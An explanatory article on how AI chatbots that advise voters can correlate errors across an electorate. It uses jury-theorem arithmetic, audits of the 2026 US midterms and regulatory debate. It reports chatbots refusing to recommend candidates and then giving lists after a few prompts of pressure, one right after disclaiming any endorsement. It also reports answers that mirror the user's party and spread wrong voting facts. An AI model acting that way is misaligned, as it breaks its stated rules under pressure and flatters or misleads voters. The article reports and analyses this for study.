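# Designing AI advisers to preserve independent political judgment

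## What is independent political judgment, and how can shared advice weaken it?

An AI adviser is an AI system, usually a chatbot, that a citizen consults about candidates, parties or policies. People have long taken political advice from newspapers, unions, churches and relatives. AI advisers concentrate that advice because a few companies run the chatbots that most people use. An error or a slant in one system can therefore reach a large part of an electorate before the same election.

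Researchers and developers have responded with designs meant to preserve voters' independent judgment. Some advisers present several perspectives or give the best argument against the user's view. Others ask questions and withhold a verdict. Other proposals would change how advice is supplied across the population, for example by spreading citizens across different models, showing them where the models disagree, or tailoring advice to each person. Proponents of all these designs appeal to independence, but the word can mean two different things.

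### Two senses of independence

A voter has personal independence when she reaches a view through reasons she has weighed and could defend, whatever others conclude. Peters, Hollbeck and colleagues (2026) start from nearly the same idea in *Polistemics*, a benchmark for how AI models relay party positions. Drawing on the philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh, they describe epistemic agency as the ability to form, hold and revise beliefs independently. They argue that a vote expresses a citizen's beliefs, so anyone who manipulates those beliefs also takes away part of her political agency. Because personal independence concerns how one person came to her views, an interviewer could look for it without knowing how anyone else voted.

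Statistical independence is a property of a group of voters. It holds when, given the facts that determine the right answer, one voter's error does not make another's more likely. The definition does not include voters' reasons for their choices.

Voters can have personal independence without having independent errors, or the reverse. Suppose a city votes on a new tram line, and two neighbours ask the same AI adviser what it would cost. The adviser gives both of them half the true figure. Each neighbour compares it with the price of more buses, thinks about who would ride the tram, and could explain her vote. Both have personal independence, but both go wrong for the same reason. Now suppose a thousand voters each copy the vote of a different uncle without asking him why. If the uncles have nothing in common, the voters' errors are unrelated, though none of them could give a reason for her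 vote.

This matters for design because an adviser can serve one aim at the expense of the other. A chatbot that explains a policy well to ten million people may improve each person's reasoning, but it also gives them all a common source of error.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

The worry about common errors rests on a theorem by the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, who in 1785 asked how likely a majority is to be right. He considered a vote between two options, one of which is correct by a standard that does not depend on the vote, with an odd number of voters to avoid ties. *Jury Theorems* (Franz Dietrich and Kai Spiekermann, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2021) sets out his two premises. The competence premise is that every voter has the same probability p of picking the correct option, and that p exceeds one half. Competence, here and below, means the probability that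 a voter or adviser picks the better option on a question that has one. The independence premise is that one voter's being right does not change the probability that another is. If both premises hold, the probability that the majority is correct rises with the number of voters and approaches certainty.

The gain is large even when individuals are barely more accurate than a coin flip. With p = 0.55, a single voter is right 55% of the time, the majority in a group of 11 about 63%, in a group of 101 about 84%, and in a group of 1,001 more than 99.9%. The last figure is so high because the share of correct votes varies less by chance in larger groups. Among 1,001 voters, the expected share is 55%, with a standard deviation of about 1.6 percentage points. The majority is wrong only if the share falls below 50%, more than three standard deviations under the expected value, which happens about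 7 times in 10,000.

All of this depends on errors having separate causes, so that one voter's mistake meets another voter's correct answer and cancels out.

### Why a secret ballot does not make voters independent

Dietrich and Spiekermann (2013) argue in *Independent Opinions?* that voters are not necessarily independent just because they vote in secret and do not talk to each other. They distinguish causal independence, where no opinion influences another, from probabilistic independence, where no opinion carries information about another. Opinions can be causally independent and still be wrong together if something else influences them all.

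Their argument concerns what must be held fixed before two competent jurors' opinions stop being correlated. If nothing is fixed, the opinions correlate because both respond to the truth. When one juror thinks the defendant guilty, guilt becomes more likely, and so does a guilty opinion from the other juror. Fixing the truth removes that link, and the usual modern statements of Condorcet's theorem fix nothing else. But suppose sunny weather makes every juror more lenient. Then even among innocent defendants, one juror's opinion still carries information about the other's, because the weather affects both. A misleading witness has the same effect. One can normally expect the remaining errors to be independent only when the truth and every common cause, including the evidence the jurors share, are held fixed. Voters who share evidence can therefore be independent only once that evidence is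 held fixed.

Fixing the evidence makes the competence premise harder to satisfy, though, because voters must now be competent on each particular body of evidence, and some evidence is misleading. Dietrich and Spiekermann give the example of a team of doctors who rely on a pregnancy test that has returned a rare false negative. Every doctor is then more likely to be wrong than right, and a second opinion based on the same test result does not help. They call such questions hard and the others easy. In their version of the theorem, each voter is right with probability p on easy questions and 1 − p on hard ones, and as the group grows, the probability of a correct majority approaches the proportion of easy questions. If one question in ten comes with misleading evidence, a huge electorate is right nine times in ten, and adding voters will not improve on that.

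An AI adviser that many people consult is a new common cause in this sense, even if nobody obeys it. Suppose all 1,001 voters read one adviser's summary of a dispute, weigh it carefully, and then decide for themselves. The summary is sound four times in five, and each reader then has a 65% chance of voting correctly. One time in five it misleads, and the chance drops to 45%. On average each reader is right 61% of the time, better than the 55% they would manage alone. Yet the majority is right only about 80% of the time, because when the summary misleads, 1,001 voters with a 45% chance each almost always produce a wrong majority.

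### One adviser and 1,001 voters

The effect is easier to calculate when some voters adopt the adviser's verdict. Theorists have studied this case since the late 1980s, calling the adviser an "opinion leader" and usually imagining a politician or a commentator.

Take the 1,001 voters again, each right with probability 0.55. Let 200 of them follow one adviser that is right 80% of the time, while the other 801 go on voting independently. Average competence rises, since (801 × 0.55 + 200 × 0.80) / 1,001 is about 0.60. What happens to the majority depends on the adviser:

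- When the adviser is right, its 200 followers supply 200 correct votes, and the others add about 441. The correct side needs 501 and wins easily.
- When the adviser is wrong, all 501 correct votes have to come from the 801 others. They can be expected to supply about 441, and a shortfall of 60 is more than four standard deviations. The correct side wins about once in 100,000 such cases.

So the majority is right when the adviser is right, which is 80% of the time. The advice made the average voter more likely to be right, but it raised the chance that the majority is wrong from less than 0.1% to 20%.

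A small share of followers is enough to cause this. Let f be the share of voters who follow. When the adviser is wrong, correct votes come only from the remaining share 1 − f, of whom a proportion p votes correctly. The correct side keeps its expected majority as long as (1 − f)p is greater than one half, so f has to stay below 1 − 1/(2p). For p = 0.55 the limit is about 9.1%, or 91 of the 1,001 voters in the example. The other 910 then cast an expected 500.5 correct votes, exactly half the total. *Jury Theorems*, a handbook chapter by Dietrich and Spiekermann that shares its title with the encyclopedia entry, reports the same limit for a model in which every voter follows the leader with some probability. Below the limit, the probability of a correct majority still approaches 1 as the electorate grows. The table shows the change for 1,001 voters and an adviser that is right 80% of the time.

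| Followers | Average competence | Majority right when the adviser errs | Majority right overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 55.0% | (no adviser) | 99.9% |
| 50 (5%) | 56.2% | 93% | 98.6% |
| 91 (9.1%) | 57.3% | 50% | 90% |
| 130 (13%) | 58.2% | 7% | 81% |
| 200 (20%) | 60.0% | almost never | 80% |

The limit depends on how large a majority the other voters can form against the adviser's error, not on how often the adviser errs. If the other voters are right 51% of the time, a wrong adviser can overturn their majority with only 2% of the electorate following it. If they are right 70% of the time, it takes almost 29%, and it never takes more than half, however accurate they are.

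The 9% limit may not hold in a real election. The calculation assumes that followers copy the verdict every time and would otherwise have been as competent as everyone else. If the followers are mostly the least informed voters, the remaining voters are more competent than average and the limit is higher. The calculation also assumes one adviser, or several whose errors coincide; followers of advisers with unrelated errors would form separate, smaller blocks. Peters and colleagues cite an estimate that up to 13% of eligible voters used conversational AI during the 2024 British general election, but they did not all use the same system, and people who consult a chatbot do not necessarily follow its advice.

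### The effective number of votes

The effective number of votes is the number of independent votes that would carry as much information as a given number of correlated ones. Before this idea was applied to voting, Clemen and Winkler (1985) found in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* that a set of dependent sources is equivalent to a smaller set of independent ones.

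For votes the formula takes a few lines to derive, and *Diversity Combining for Multi-Path LLM Reasoning* (2026), a paper on pooling answers from language models, has the steps. Score a correct vote as 1 and a wrong vote as 0. Each vote then has variance p(1 − p), and the average of n independent votes has variance p(1 − p)/n. If every pair of votes has correlation r, each of the n(n − 1) ordered pairs adds a covariance of r × p(1 − p), and the variance of the average becomes

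p(1 − p) × (1 + (n − 1)r) / n.

The effective number is the number of independent votes whose average would vary just as much:

effective number of votes = n / (1 + (n − 1)r).

When the correlation differs between pairs of voters, r is the average, provided that the voters are about equally competent. Even small values of r matter, because n multiplies them. As n grows, the effective number of votes levels off at 1/r. With an average correlation of 0.01, an electorate of fifty million casts the equivalent of at most 100 independent votes.

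To use the formula for advice one has to get from "a fifth of voters follow" to a value of r. Karge (2026), in *Bridging Dependence*, has worked out the translation. He lets each voter follow the adviser with probability f and otherwise decide alone. If the adviser has accuracy q, and m is the voters' average competence after the advice, then

r = f² × q(1 − q) / (m(1 − m)).

When the adviser is as competent as the voters, r equals f². With the example's values of f = 0.2, q = 0.8 and m = 0.6, r is about 0.027. The 1,001 votes are then equivalent to about 36 independent votes, and a million votes from an electorate with the same habits would be equivalent to fewer than 38.

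This number does not determine how often the majority is right. *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), which concerns teams of language models, approximates the majority's accuracy by treating the correlated group as an independent group of the effective size. An independent group of 36 voters with a competence of 0.6 reaches a correct majority about 89% of the time, but the true figure in the example is 80%. The approximation can also be too low. *The Phases of Hierarchy* (2026) describes a case where all voters copy one common source on some occasions and vote independently on the rest. If they copy on a tenth of occasions, with p = 0.55 throughout, every pair of votes has a correlation of 0.1. An electorate of 1,001 then has an effective size of about 10, and the approximation predicts a correct majority 62% of the time. The majority is actually right about 95% of the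 time, because all 1,001 voters vote independently on nine occasions out of ten.

The effective number measures how much the average vote fluctuates. Whether the majority fails also depends on whether enough votes move together to push the result past 50%. Evaluating an adviser requires both figures.

### Correlation that fades as the electorate grows

Voters have never been strictly independent, but elections may still work tolerably. *Epistemic democracy with correlated voters* (Pivato, 2017) shows why some correlation need not do harm. In its main theorem, a large electorate is nearly certain to reach the correct answer if the average covariance between voters' errors shrinks towards zero as the electorate grows, each voter's expected vote points to the right answer, and individual votes are not too erratic. Because the covariance condition applies to errors rather than votes, agreement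 alone does not show that voters have lost their independence. Two voters who are always right always agree, yet their errors have no covariance.

Pivato applies the theorem to social networks. If people's errors correlate only with those of their direct contacts, the condition holds as long as the average number of contacts grows more slowly than the population, even if some people have enormous numbers of contacts. Families, workplaces and local newspapers plausibly satisfy the condition, since household size, for example, does not grow in proportion to a city's population. The condition fails in a network where each person has a fixed chance of being linked to every other person, because the average number of contacts then grows in proportion to the population.

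A widely used AI adviser resembles that second network, because if its share of the electorate is constant, its following grows as the electorate does. By Karge's formula, the covariance between two voters in the example is f² × q(1 − q) = 0.0064, whether there are a thousand voters or a hundred million. Pivato's result therefore doesn't apply to an adviser with a fixed market share. This doesn't mean the majority will be wrong, since his condition is sufficient but not necessary. If 5% of voters follow the adviser, the covariance doesn't shrink as the electorate grows, but the other voters in a large electorate with p = 0.55 would still outvote the followers when the adviser is wrong.

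Negative correlation between voters' errors is even better than no correlation, and Pivato suggests that exposing voters to diverse information and opposing opinions can encourage it.

### The case for a very accurate adviser

A shared source might be worth its risks if the adviser is good enough. Pivato cites the philosopher David Estlund, who showed in 1994 that opinion leaders can, under certain conditions, make a majority more reliable. For example, if each member of a committee judges independently and is right 55% of the time, the committee needs about 70 members before its majority is right as often as an adviser with 80% accuracy. A smaller committee would be right more often if it followed the adviser.

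Whether shared advice helps a large electorate depends on how often the majority would have been right without it. The 99.9% in the example overstates this because it assumes perfect independence, which no electorate has. Suppose instead, along the lines of Dietrich and Spiekermann, that three questions in four are easy, with each voter right 60% of the time, and that one in four is hard, with each voter right 40% of the time. Average competence is still 0.55, but the majority of the 1,001 voters is now right only about 75% of the time, because it gets nearly all the hard questions wrong. If 200 of the voters follow a shared adviser that is right 80% of the time on easy and hard questions alike, this raises the majority's accuracy to about 80%.

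An adviser helps because it is often right on questions where the public is misled. If it had absorbed the same misleading evidence as voters, it would fail on the same questions and couldn't correct their mistakes. An adviser's accuracy on these questions therefore matters more than its overall accuracy, but it is also the hardest to establish, because most people believe the wrong answer.

There is also a political difficulty. Steingrüber and Baum (2025), in *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, point out that advocates of rule by experts can also use the jury theorem, by limiting the vote to experts. Relying on one excellent adviser extends that reasoning to an electorate of one. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Estlund replies to rule by experts that nobody can identify levels of competence beyond reasonable doubt, so the people excluded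 could rightfully object to being ruled by the rest. This reply has less force against AI advisers, since they take away nobody's vote and citizens may ignore them. It still applies to some extent, because the 80% in the example is assumed and voters cannot look up the corresponding figure for a real chatbot.

Accurate advice also doesn't make a voter's judgment more independent. A voter who copies a correct verdict has no more reason for her vote than one who copies a mistaken verdict.

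### Questions without a correct answer

The discussion since Condorcet's theorem has assumed that one option is better. Some critics deny this about politics, where they say people choose between values or preferences. If they are right, voters on such questions can't be right or wrong, so competence as defined above doesn't apply to them. Statistical independence then has nothing to protect, and only personal independence is at stake. Steingrüber and Baum add that applying the jury theorem to a moral question assumes there is an objective fact about it, which is disputed.

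Dietrich and Spiekermann argue that whether a political question has a correct answer depends largely on its wording. Asking British voters whether they prefer to stay in the European Union calls for a preference, whereas asking whether membership is better for the United Kingdom calls for a judgment that can be mistaken. The 2016 referendum asked what the country should do, and whether that has a correct answer depends on the meaning of "should" and on one's view of ethics. Their encyclopedia entry notes that the theorem can apply even when the standard of correctness is one that a society has constructed for itself, so long as it existed before the vote. They also point out that, besides values, many political decisions depend on ordinary facts, such as what a policy would cost or how many people it would reach.

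They also discuss truths specific to each voter. A citizen can be wrong about which option best satisfies her own preferences, even if no option is best for everyone. This is probably the most important case for AI advisers, because voters often ask which party agrees with them. If an adviser misstates a party's position on rent control, many voters who care about the issue will choose the wrong party for their own preferences, and they will all err in the same direction. This is a common error in the statistical sense, even if there is no fact about whether rent control is a good idea.

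On some questions, voters agree on the facts and know what each party offers, but differ over how much weight to give values such as liberty or equality. According to the critics, none of the calculations above apply to these questions. On this view, an adviser could move a million voters towards the same weighting without causing any errors, and the objection would have to be that those voters had not done the weighing themselves.

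## What do chatbots now do when asked how to vote?

How far these calculations apply to real elections depends on how many people consult chatbots about politics and on what the chatbots tell them. The US midterm elections of 3 November 2026 provided evidence on both.

### How many people ask

The most cautious estimate comes from Pew Research Center's *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* (2026), a survey of 5,273 US adults in mid-October. About half of US adults use chatbots, but only 8% said they were using them to find out about the 2026 elections. Of that 8%, 76% wanted to know where candidates stood on the issues, 71% wanted to check claims they had seen elsewhere, and 40%, or about 3% of all adults, wanted suggestions for how to vote.

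Other surveys give much higher figures. The National Conference on Citizenship, a civic organisation, found that two in five Americans had used AI tools to look for election information, according to Infobae's *Casi el 40% de las respuestas de chatbots sobre las elecciones* (2026). Prem and Kshirsagar (2026), in *AI Election Policy*, cite a 2024 survey in which 27% of voters said they asked AI tools about elections at least monthly. The wording may explain part of the gap. Pew asked about chatbots and a single election, while "AI tools" could include the AI summaries that appear above search results.

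Erikson (2026) reports in *Chatbot Voting Advice Could Help and Harm Voters. Let's Regulate Accordingly* that before the May 2026 local elections, nearly 5% of British voters had already used a chatbot to decide how to vote. One in ten Dutch citizens planned to do so before their October 2025 parliamentary election.

Records of actual conversations suggest that people rarely ask chatbots how to vote. *What We Now Know About AI and Elections* (Bode and Groome, 2026) describes work by Jonathan Nagler of New York University, who found that between 5% and 18% of the queries in his two datasets were political. Users asked for facts much more often than for judgments such as whom to vote for. Anthropic, which makes Claude, told NPR that requests for voting advice appeared in about 0.01% of US Claude conversations in one week of September. The share was probably higher in late October, since Free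 Systems' *Mapping America's Political Conversations with Claude*, an analysis of Anthropic's data, found that people seek more political information as elections approach.

Even if everyone in this 3% used the same chatbot and obeyed it, they would be well under the 9% limit in the example of 1,001 voters. But the limit is nearer 2% when a question splits the other voters almost evenly, so 3% could then be too many. The larger number who ask only for facts can also share a mistake without following anyone's recommendation.

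### Refusals and how they give way

*AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* describes how NPR, the US public broadcaster, tested whether chatbots would name candidates. Reporters gave ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and Meta AI the same prompts about five New York races, from governor to state assembly. They posed as three voters: a liberal in Brooklyn concerned about abortion rights, an independent in Brooklyn concerned about the cost of living, and a conservative in western New York who opposed gun regulations.

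All five chatbots declined to recommend anyone when first asked. The reporters then wrote that the user had no time to read about the candidates. For the liberal voter, they asked for a list of the most left-leaning candidates, particularly on abortion. After two or three prompts, every chatbot except Gemini produced a list. Claude gave one name per race, and Grok offered "a simple, quick list" just after saying that it was not partisan and endorsed nobody. Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026) reports that the four chatbots did this for both the liberal and the conservative voter, but that none did so for the independent.

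OpenAI objected that the test deliberately sought a particular response and did not represent how most voters use ChatGPT. Anthropic pointed out that Claude had framed its lists as answers to the criteria in the prompts. That point has some merit, because naming the most left-leaning candidate is a factual task and the user has supplied the value judgment herself. Still, she receives a name chosen on one criterion, and the list lets her vote without learning anything else about the candidate.

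Princeton University's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP) used many more prompts than NPR and pushed less hard, as CITP Blog's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026) explains. In the last days before the vote, CITP recruited 160 ChatGPT users in five states with close Senate races, and a browser extension sent the same questions through each person's own account. To test voting advice, CITP named a priority, such as the cost of living, and asked whom to vote for. ChatGPT explicitly recommended a candidate in 2 of 576 answers.

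CITP repeated the audit about a week after the election, asking whom the user should have voted for. CITP Blog's *After the election, ChatGPT will (sometimes) tell you who you should have* (2026) reports recommendations in 34 of 616 answers, most of them for Democrats. The researchers could not tell whether the end of the campaign or the past tense caused the change. These recommendations came too late to affect the result, and refusals had been nearly universal before the election.

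ChatGPT refused when asked plainly how to vote, but complied under slight pressure. The voters who apply that pressure are probably those with the least time to read about candidates, who are also the most likely to copy a list.

### How often the answers are wrong

The largest audit of the midterms came from Innovating for the Public Good (IFPG), a US nonprofit. *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026), by IFPG's founder, reports the interim results. A consultancy ran the audit, taking questions word for word from Google's autocomplete suggestions so that they would resemble what voters type. The questions covered likely winners, policy platforms, candidates' backgrounds, controversies and voting rules in 63 close races. By late October the researchers had collected 151,872 answers from seven services: ChatGPT, Claude,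 Copilot, Gemini, Perplexity and two AI features of Google Search.

In a sample from October, 5.1% of all answers contained a clear factual error, and 10.9% contained a clear error or a misleading claim. The chatbots did worse on questions about how to vote, where 13.9% of answers were outdated or inaccurate and 5.9% could have caused a voter to miss a deadline, try to vote on the wrong day or skip a required step. For example, Claude gave registration deadlines for a Michigan district that were later than the real ones.

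About three quarters of the clear errors came from two services, Claude and Copilot. When asked how to vote, ChatGPT gave a wrong or outdated answer about one time in ten, Copilot one time in four and Claude one time in three. Voting questions asked in Spanish ended in a refusal, an error or no answer 32% of the time, compared with 14% for the same questions in English.

Anthropic disputed IFPG's method. IFPG had put some of its questions through an application programming interface (API), which software developers use to reach a model, and Anthropic said that some of Claude's safeguards may not have been active there. IFPG replied that it had separately compared Claude's answers through the API and the website and found them similar. Anthropic's objection is reasonable in principle, because the consumer app adds instructions and search tools that a bare model lacks, and Bot Mutiny reports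 that Anthropic had recently changed Claude's default instructions on voting advice. IFPG's comparison only partly answers the objection, because IFPG did the comparison internally.

Other audits differ on how accurate chatbots are overall. Bode and Groome report that Kevin Greene of Princeton found most answers about when, where and how to vote to be accurate 92% to 95% of the time. Forum AI, a company that evaluates models, found at least one factual error in nearly 40% of answers about the midterms. Infobae points out that the news agency AFP, which publicised this result, did not report how many questions Forum AI had asked or how it scored the answers. The figures come from different questions, models and definitions of an error, so none of them measures the accuracy of chatbots in general.

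Some of these mistakes have little to do with political judgment. A wrong deadline may keep a citizen from voting, but it doesn't change her view of the candidates. Mistakes about the candidates are more relevant to the problem of common errors. In Forum AI's test, Claude described a North Carolina congressman as a former school superintendent, a post that someone else had held. If the model repeats this mistake to everyone who asks about the race, many voters will weigh the same false qualification.

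### The developers' approach: no endorsements, balanced answers

In 2024 Google mostly kept Gemini from answering election questions and sent users elsewhere. In 2026 it lets Gemini answer them. Prem and Kshirsagar see the same tendency among the leading providers, whose chatbots now answer questions about candidates as well as voting procedures. The providers still try not to choose for the user.

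According to the companies' published policies, ChatGPT answers procedural questions using information from Democracy Works, a nonprofit that works with election officials. Anthropic shows a banner that directs users to a tool from the same nonprofit, and Google offers its own civic data service and also refers users to Democracy Works. OpenAI and Google take live results from the Associated Press. On candidates and policies, Google says it aims to be reliable and neutral and to offer a range of perspectives. Microsoft and xAI have published no election policy for their chatbots, and Meta's election policy does not cover Meta AI.

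OpenAI and Anthropic explain neutrality in more detail. OpenAI writes that ChatGPT should not manipulate users or conceal relevant facts or viewpoints to nudge them. It says that when its models show bias, they mostly express personal opinions, cover one side more fully or use charged language. Anthropic uses the term "political even-handedness" and says Claude should make the strongest case for most viewpoints when asked, represent several perspectives where people disagree about facts or morals, prefer neutral terms to loaded ones, and avoid offering unsolicited opinions.

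Both companies have turned these definitions into tests. OpenAI's test, published in October 2025, consists of about 500 questions on 100 topics, with wording that ranges from neutral to strongly liberal or strongly conservative. Another language model grades each answer between 0 and 1 for five faults:

- dismissing the user's viewpoint
- amplifying the charged language of the question
- stating political opinions as the model's own
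- covering one side more fully than the other
- declining to engage without good reason

On this measure OpenAI reported 30% less bias in its GPT-5 models than in their predecessors.

Anthropic's test, published a month later, uses pairs of prompts that make the same request from opposite sides, such as an essay in favour of each party's health policy. A grading model compares the two answers for depth, engagement and quality. It also checks whether the answers acknowledge opposing arguments and whether the model refused to help. A model scores badly if it writes three careful paragraphs for one party and one cursory sentence for the other, even if neither answer states the model's own opinion.

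### Whether a neutral answer protects independence

Refusing to endorse addresses one of the dangers described earlier. If the adviser gives no verdict, no block of followers can copy it, and each voter has to make the final decision herself. That helps both personal and statistical independence, as long as the adviser keeps refusing.

A chatbot that treats both sides alike is still a common source of evidence. In the earlier example of the tram line vote, a chatbot could set out the case for and against the tram at equal length and in neutral words, decline to say which is better, and still give half the true cost. The answer would do well on both companies' tests, because they measure whether a model treats the two sides alike and don't check the cost figure. The tests also don't compare what different citizens receive, so a selection of facts counts the same whether it reaches ten people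 or ten million. OpenAI also left web search out of its test, although search supplies much of what a voter reads about a candidate.

CITP's audits give some idea of how often chatbots give different users answers that draw on the same sources. Before the election, ChatGPT cited Democracy Works in 78% of its answers to requests for voting advice, and it cited Ballotpedia, an online encyclopedia of US politics, in 38% of all answers. Relying on the same few sources is harmless or even useful for questions about polling places and deadlines, because these have one right answer and election officials know it. It is riskier on contested matters, because everyone who relies on a source misses what it leaves out.

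The audits also found a shared lean towards the Democratic side. Two language models rated each answer from −3 (favouring the Democratic side) to +3 (favouring the Republican side). On a set of news questions that CITP asked in both rounds, the average was about −0.9 each time. Only 30% of all answers before the election were rated roughly neutral. A lean this steady affects nearly every user, although ChatGPT also moved its answers slightly towards the user's own party (mirroring). The ratings need some caution because they came from commercial language models, and because bad news about a Republican administration could lower an answer's score even if the answer was fair.

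Neutral wording can also hide how a model selects what to look up. Tapan Parikh of Cornell University and his design studio asked two models, through their APIs, to name one candidate in each of nearly 500 races and forbade them to hedge. Grok chose Republicans in 92% of its answers and OpenAI's model chose Democrats in 97%, according to IBTimes UK's *Grok Picks Republicans in 92% of US Election Races*. The consumer apps declined the same request, and OpenAI objected that the API does not reflect what its users see. That is true of the verdicts, but the searches behind them may matter more. OpenAI's model more often looked up candidates' positions on healthcare and abortion, while Grok more often looked up immigration, taxes, crime and energy. If the consumer apps search in a similar way, a voter who asks for a balanced comparison gets one built around topics the model picked, and she has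 no reason to notice the topics it left out.

Outsiders can exploit chatbots' reliance on the same sources. Uno TV's *Revelan que la IA citó fuentes erróneas al responder búsquedas* describes an investigation by Caucus AI, an independent research project, which found that anonymous voter guides written by AI appeared in 7% of ChatGPT's election answers up to August 2026 and 18% in September, close to Wikipedia's 21%. The researchers also built fake websites under the names of real candidates. Within 48 hours, chatbots were citing one that had cost $12. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that even without deception, chatbots probably favour candidates who are more vocal in the local press and on social media, because their views are easier to find.

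Readers cannot reliably spot such problems by how an answer looks. In an earlier study of more than 3,100 questions, Forum AI found that the most professional-looking answers with the strongest-looking citations were also the most likely to contain buried factual errors, according to The Straits Times' *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms*. A calm, balanced tone may therefore make a common error harder to catch.

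### The rules that apply

The European Union's AI Act classes AI systems as high-risk if they are intended to influence how people vote or the outcome of an election or referendum. This category excludes tools whose output voters never see, such as software for planning a campaign's logistics. Providers of high-risk systems have to manage risks, test for accuracy, keep records and allow for human oversight.

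Whether the category covers a general chatbot depends on the word "intended". Under the Act, a system's intended purpose is the use its provider specifies, including in instructions and advertising. A company that sells a general assistant and states that the assistant does not tell people how to vote can argue that influencing votes is not part of its intended purpose, even if millions of people use it to choose a party. A party's own persuasion bot would fall within the category much more clearly. The question has no immediate consequences, because the EU has postponed the duties for this category from August 2026 to 2 December 2027.

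The United States has no federal law on AI in elections. A July 2025 executive order, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", bars federal agencies from buying models that fail a test of "ideological neutrality", according to The New Republic. The order places no duty on companies that answer voters' questions, but it could still influence consumer products if a company trains one model for both the government and the public. There is little sign of that so far. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?*, which tested seven chatbots with political quizzes, found that only Grok had changed noticeably in response to the shift in Washington.

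Brazil has gone furthest in restricting chatbot voting advice. Its Superior Electoral Tribunal banned such advice in March 2026. The Dutch data protection authority instead warned voters, after it found that popular chatbots recommended two of fifteen parties far too often.

### Arguments over regulation

Erikson argues for regulation because chatbots pose several risks that voters cannot see for themselves. Companies that sell advertising in free chatbots could let campaigns pay for a place in the answers. A chatbot's owner could promote the parties it favours. Outside the United States, many citizens depend on American products that their own governments have little control over. A further reason for regulation is that the companies set their own rules, measure their own bias and can change either without notice. CITP detected the shift in ChatGPT's behaviour after the election only because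 it had recruited volunteers and asked the same questions twice.

Opponents of strict rules can ask what voters would do without the chatbot, a point The Philadelphia Inquirer also reports. Few people will spend hours in a county office reading about candidates for minor posts. Adam Johnson, a West Virginia voter in NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote*, spent hours using ChatGPT to compare the candidates in every race on his ballot by principles he had stated, which a ban would have prevented. Erikson adds that conventional voting guides mostly attract people who are already educated and interested in politics, whereas a chatbot can adapt its explanations to what other people know.

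A ban on advice would also miss much of the problem, because the evidence above suggests that voters more often share errors through facts and emphasis than through advice. It would be hard to enforce, too, since NPR easily got past refusals that the companies had designed themselves.

Another danger of rules about content is that officials would decide what counts as neutral. The New Republic also reports that in July 2025 Missouri's attorney general sent formal demands to four technology companies, including Google and OpenAI, after their chatbots ranked Donald Trump last among recent presidents on antisemitism. If a government could require every chatbot to describe a dispute in an approved way, any mistake in the approved version would reach the users of all of them. Differences between rival products now limit how far one error can spread, and those differences would disappear.

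Erikson would require companies to disclose political advertising, adopt internal policies on voting advice and submit to independent audits, whose results journalists could publicise, but would not prescribe chatbots' answers. The EU already requires such audits of large online platforms under its Digital Services Act, but in 2024 California's governor vetoed a bill that would have required them for AI models. Auditors would need access to the consumer apps as well as the API. Otherwise, companies could keep responding to bad results by saying that the test examined a different product from the one voters use, as Anthropic and OpenAI did in 2026.

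## How can one measure whether an adviser preserves independence?

Independence is a property of voters, so measuring it requires comparing people who have used an adviser with people who have not. Auditors of the 2026 midterms instead studied what chatbots wrote.

### Why a change of mind proves little

The simplest approach, asking people for their opinions before and after they use the adviser, cannot distinguish learning from manipulation, because both can change opinions. A voter might turn against a new tax because a chatbot correctly told her that it would cost her family twice what she thought, or because it listed every drawback and left out the benefits. An unchanged opinion is no easier to interpret, since she may have weighed the objections and rejected them, or the chatbot may have told her what she wanted to hear.

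Potter, Lai and colleagues (2024) ran into this problem in *Hidden Persuaders*, a study conducted during the 2024 US presidential campaign, while Joe Biden was still the expected Democratic nominee. They had 695 registered voters each discuss the candidates' policies with one of three language models over five exchanges. Before and after the conversation, participants divided 100 points between Biden and Donald Trump. Biden's average rose from 50.8 to 52.4 points, although nobody had told the models to persuade. Some participants who moved towards Biden praised the points the chatbot had made, which suggests they learned from it. But the models' answers favoured Biden whichever candidate the participant supported, which suggests a slant. Potter and colleagues say they cannot tell which aspect of the conversations changed people's minds.

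Biden's existing supporters stayed at about 93 points, although many said the conversation had strengthened their belief. The scale could not register any increase in support among those who began at 100, its maximum.

### What to measure instead

In the table, the measures taken on individual voters bear on personal independence, and those taken on the electorate bear on statistical independence.

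| Measure | Concerns | How to take it |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge gained | Individual | Test voters before and after, and compare them with users of another source |
| Reasons given later | Individual | Some days later, ask voters to justify their choice without the adviser |
| Confidence relative to knowledge | Individual | Compare how sure voters are with how often they are right |
| Resistance to wrong advice | Individual | Plant a known error in the advice and count the correct answers it overturns |
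| Spread of opinion | Electorate | Compare the standard deviation of opinions before and after |
| Correlation of errors | Electorate | Check whether users of one adviser get the same questions wrong |
| Dependence on the adviser | Electorate | Assign advisers at random and compare the votes of their users |

### Knowledge gained

*Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) compared chatbots with web search. It is also the source of the estimate that 13% of eligible British voters used conversational AI around the 2024 election. In the same survey, only 9% of respondents named chatbots as a source of their political information.

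For the main trial, the team recruited 1,147 UK residents and asked how much they agreed with true and false statements about climate change, immigration, criminal justice and COVID-19 policy. The true statements came from reports by think tanks with varied political leanings. Each participant then researched two of the four topics, using either a search engine or one of three chatbots (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 or Mistral), and rated the statements again. The two topics each participant did not research served as a comparison.

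Doing research with either tool increased participants' belief in the true statements and reduced their belief in the false ones, and the effects were almost the same size for both tools. Chatbot users also finished sooner, in about 18 minutes rather than 20. In two US experiments on crime rates and vaccine safety, Taylor and Richey's *AI chatbots and political learning* likewise found that people who used ChatGPT learned more than people who had no help, but not substantively more than people who used Google.

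The title of the British paper claims slightly more than its data support. On the scale of the statistical model, the gain from research was 0.26, and the difference between chatbots and search was 0.02 (95% interval −0.09 to 0.13). The researchers had decided in advance to treat any difference within ±0.05 as negligible. The trial did not detect a difference, but the interval extends beyond that range on both sides, so the trial cannot exclude a difference as large as half the gain from research. The chatbots were older models, mostly without web search, and participants used them for one short session.

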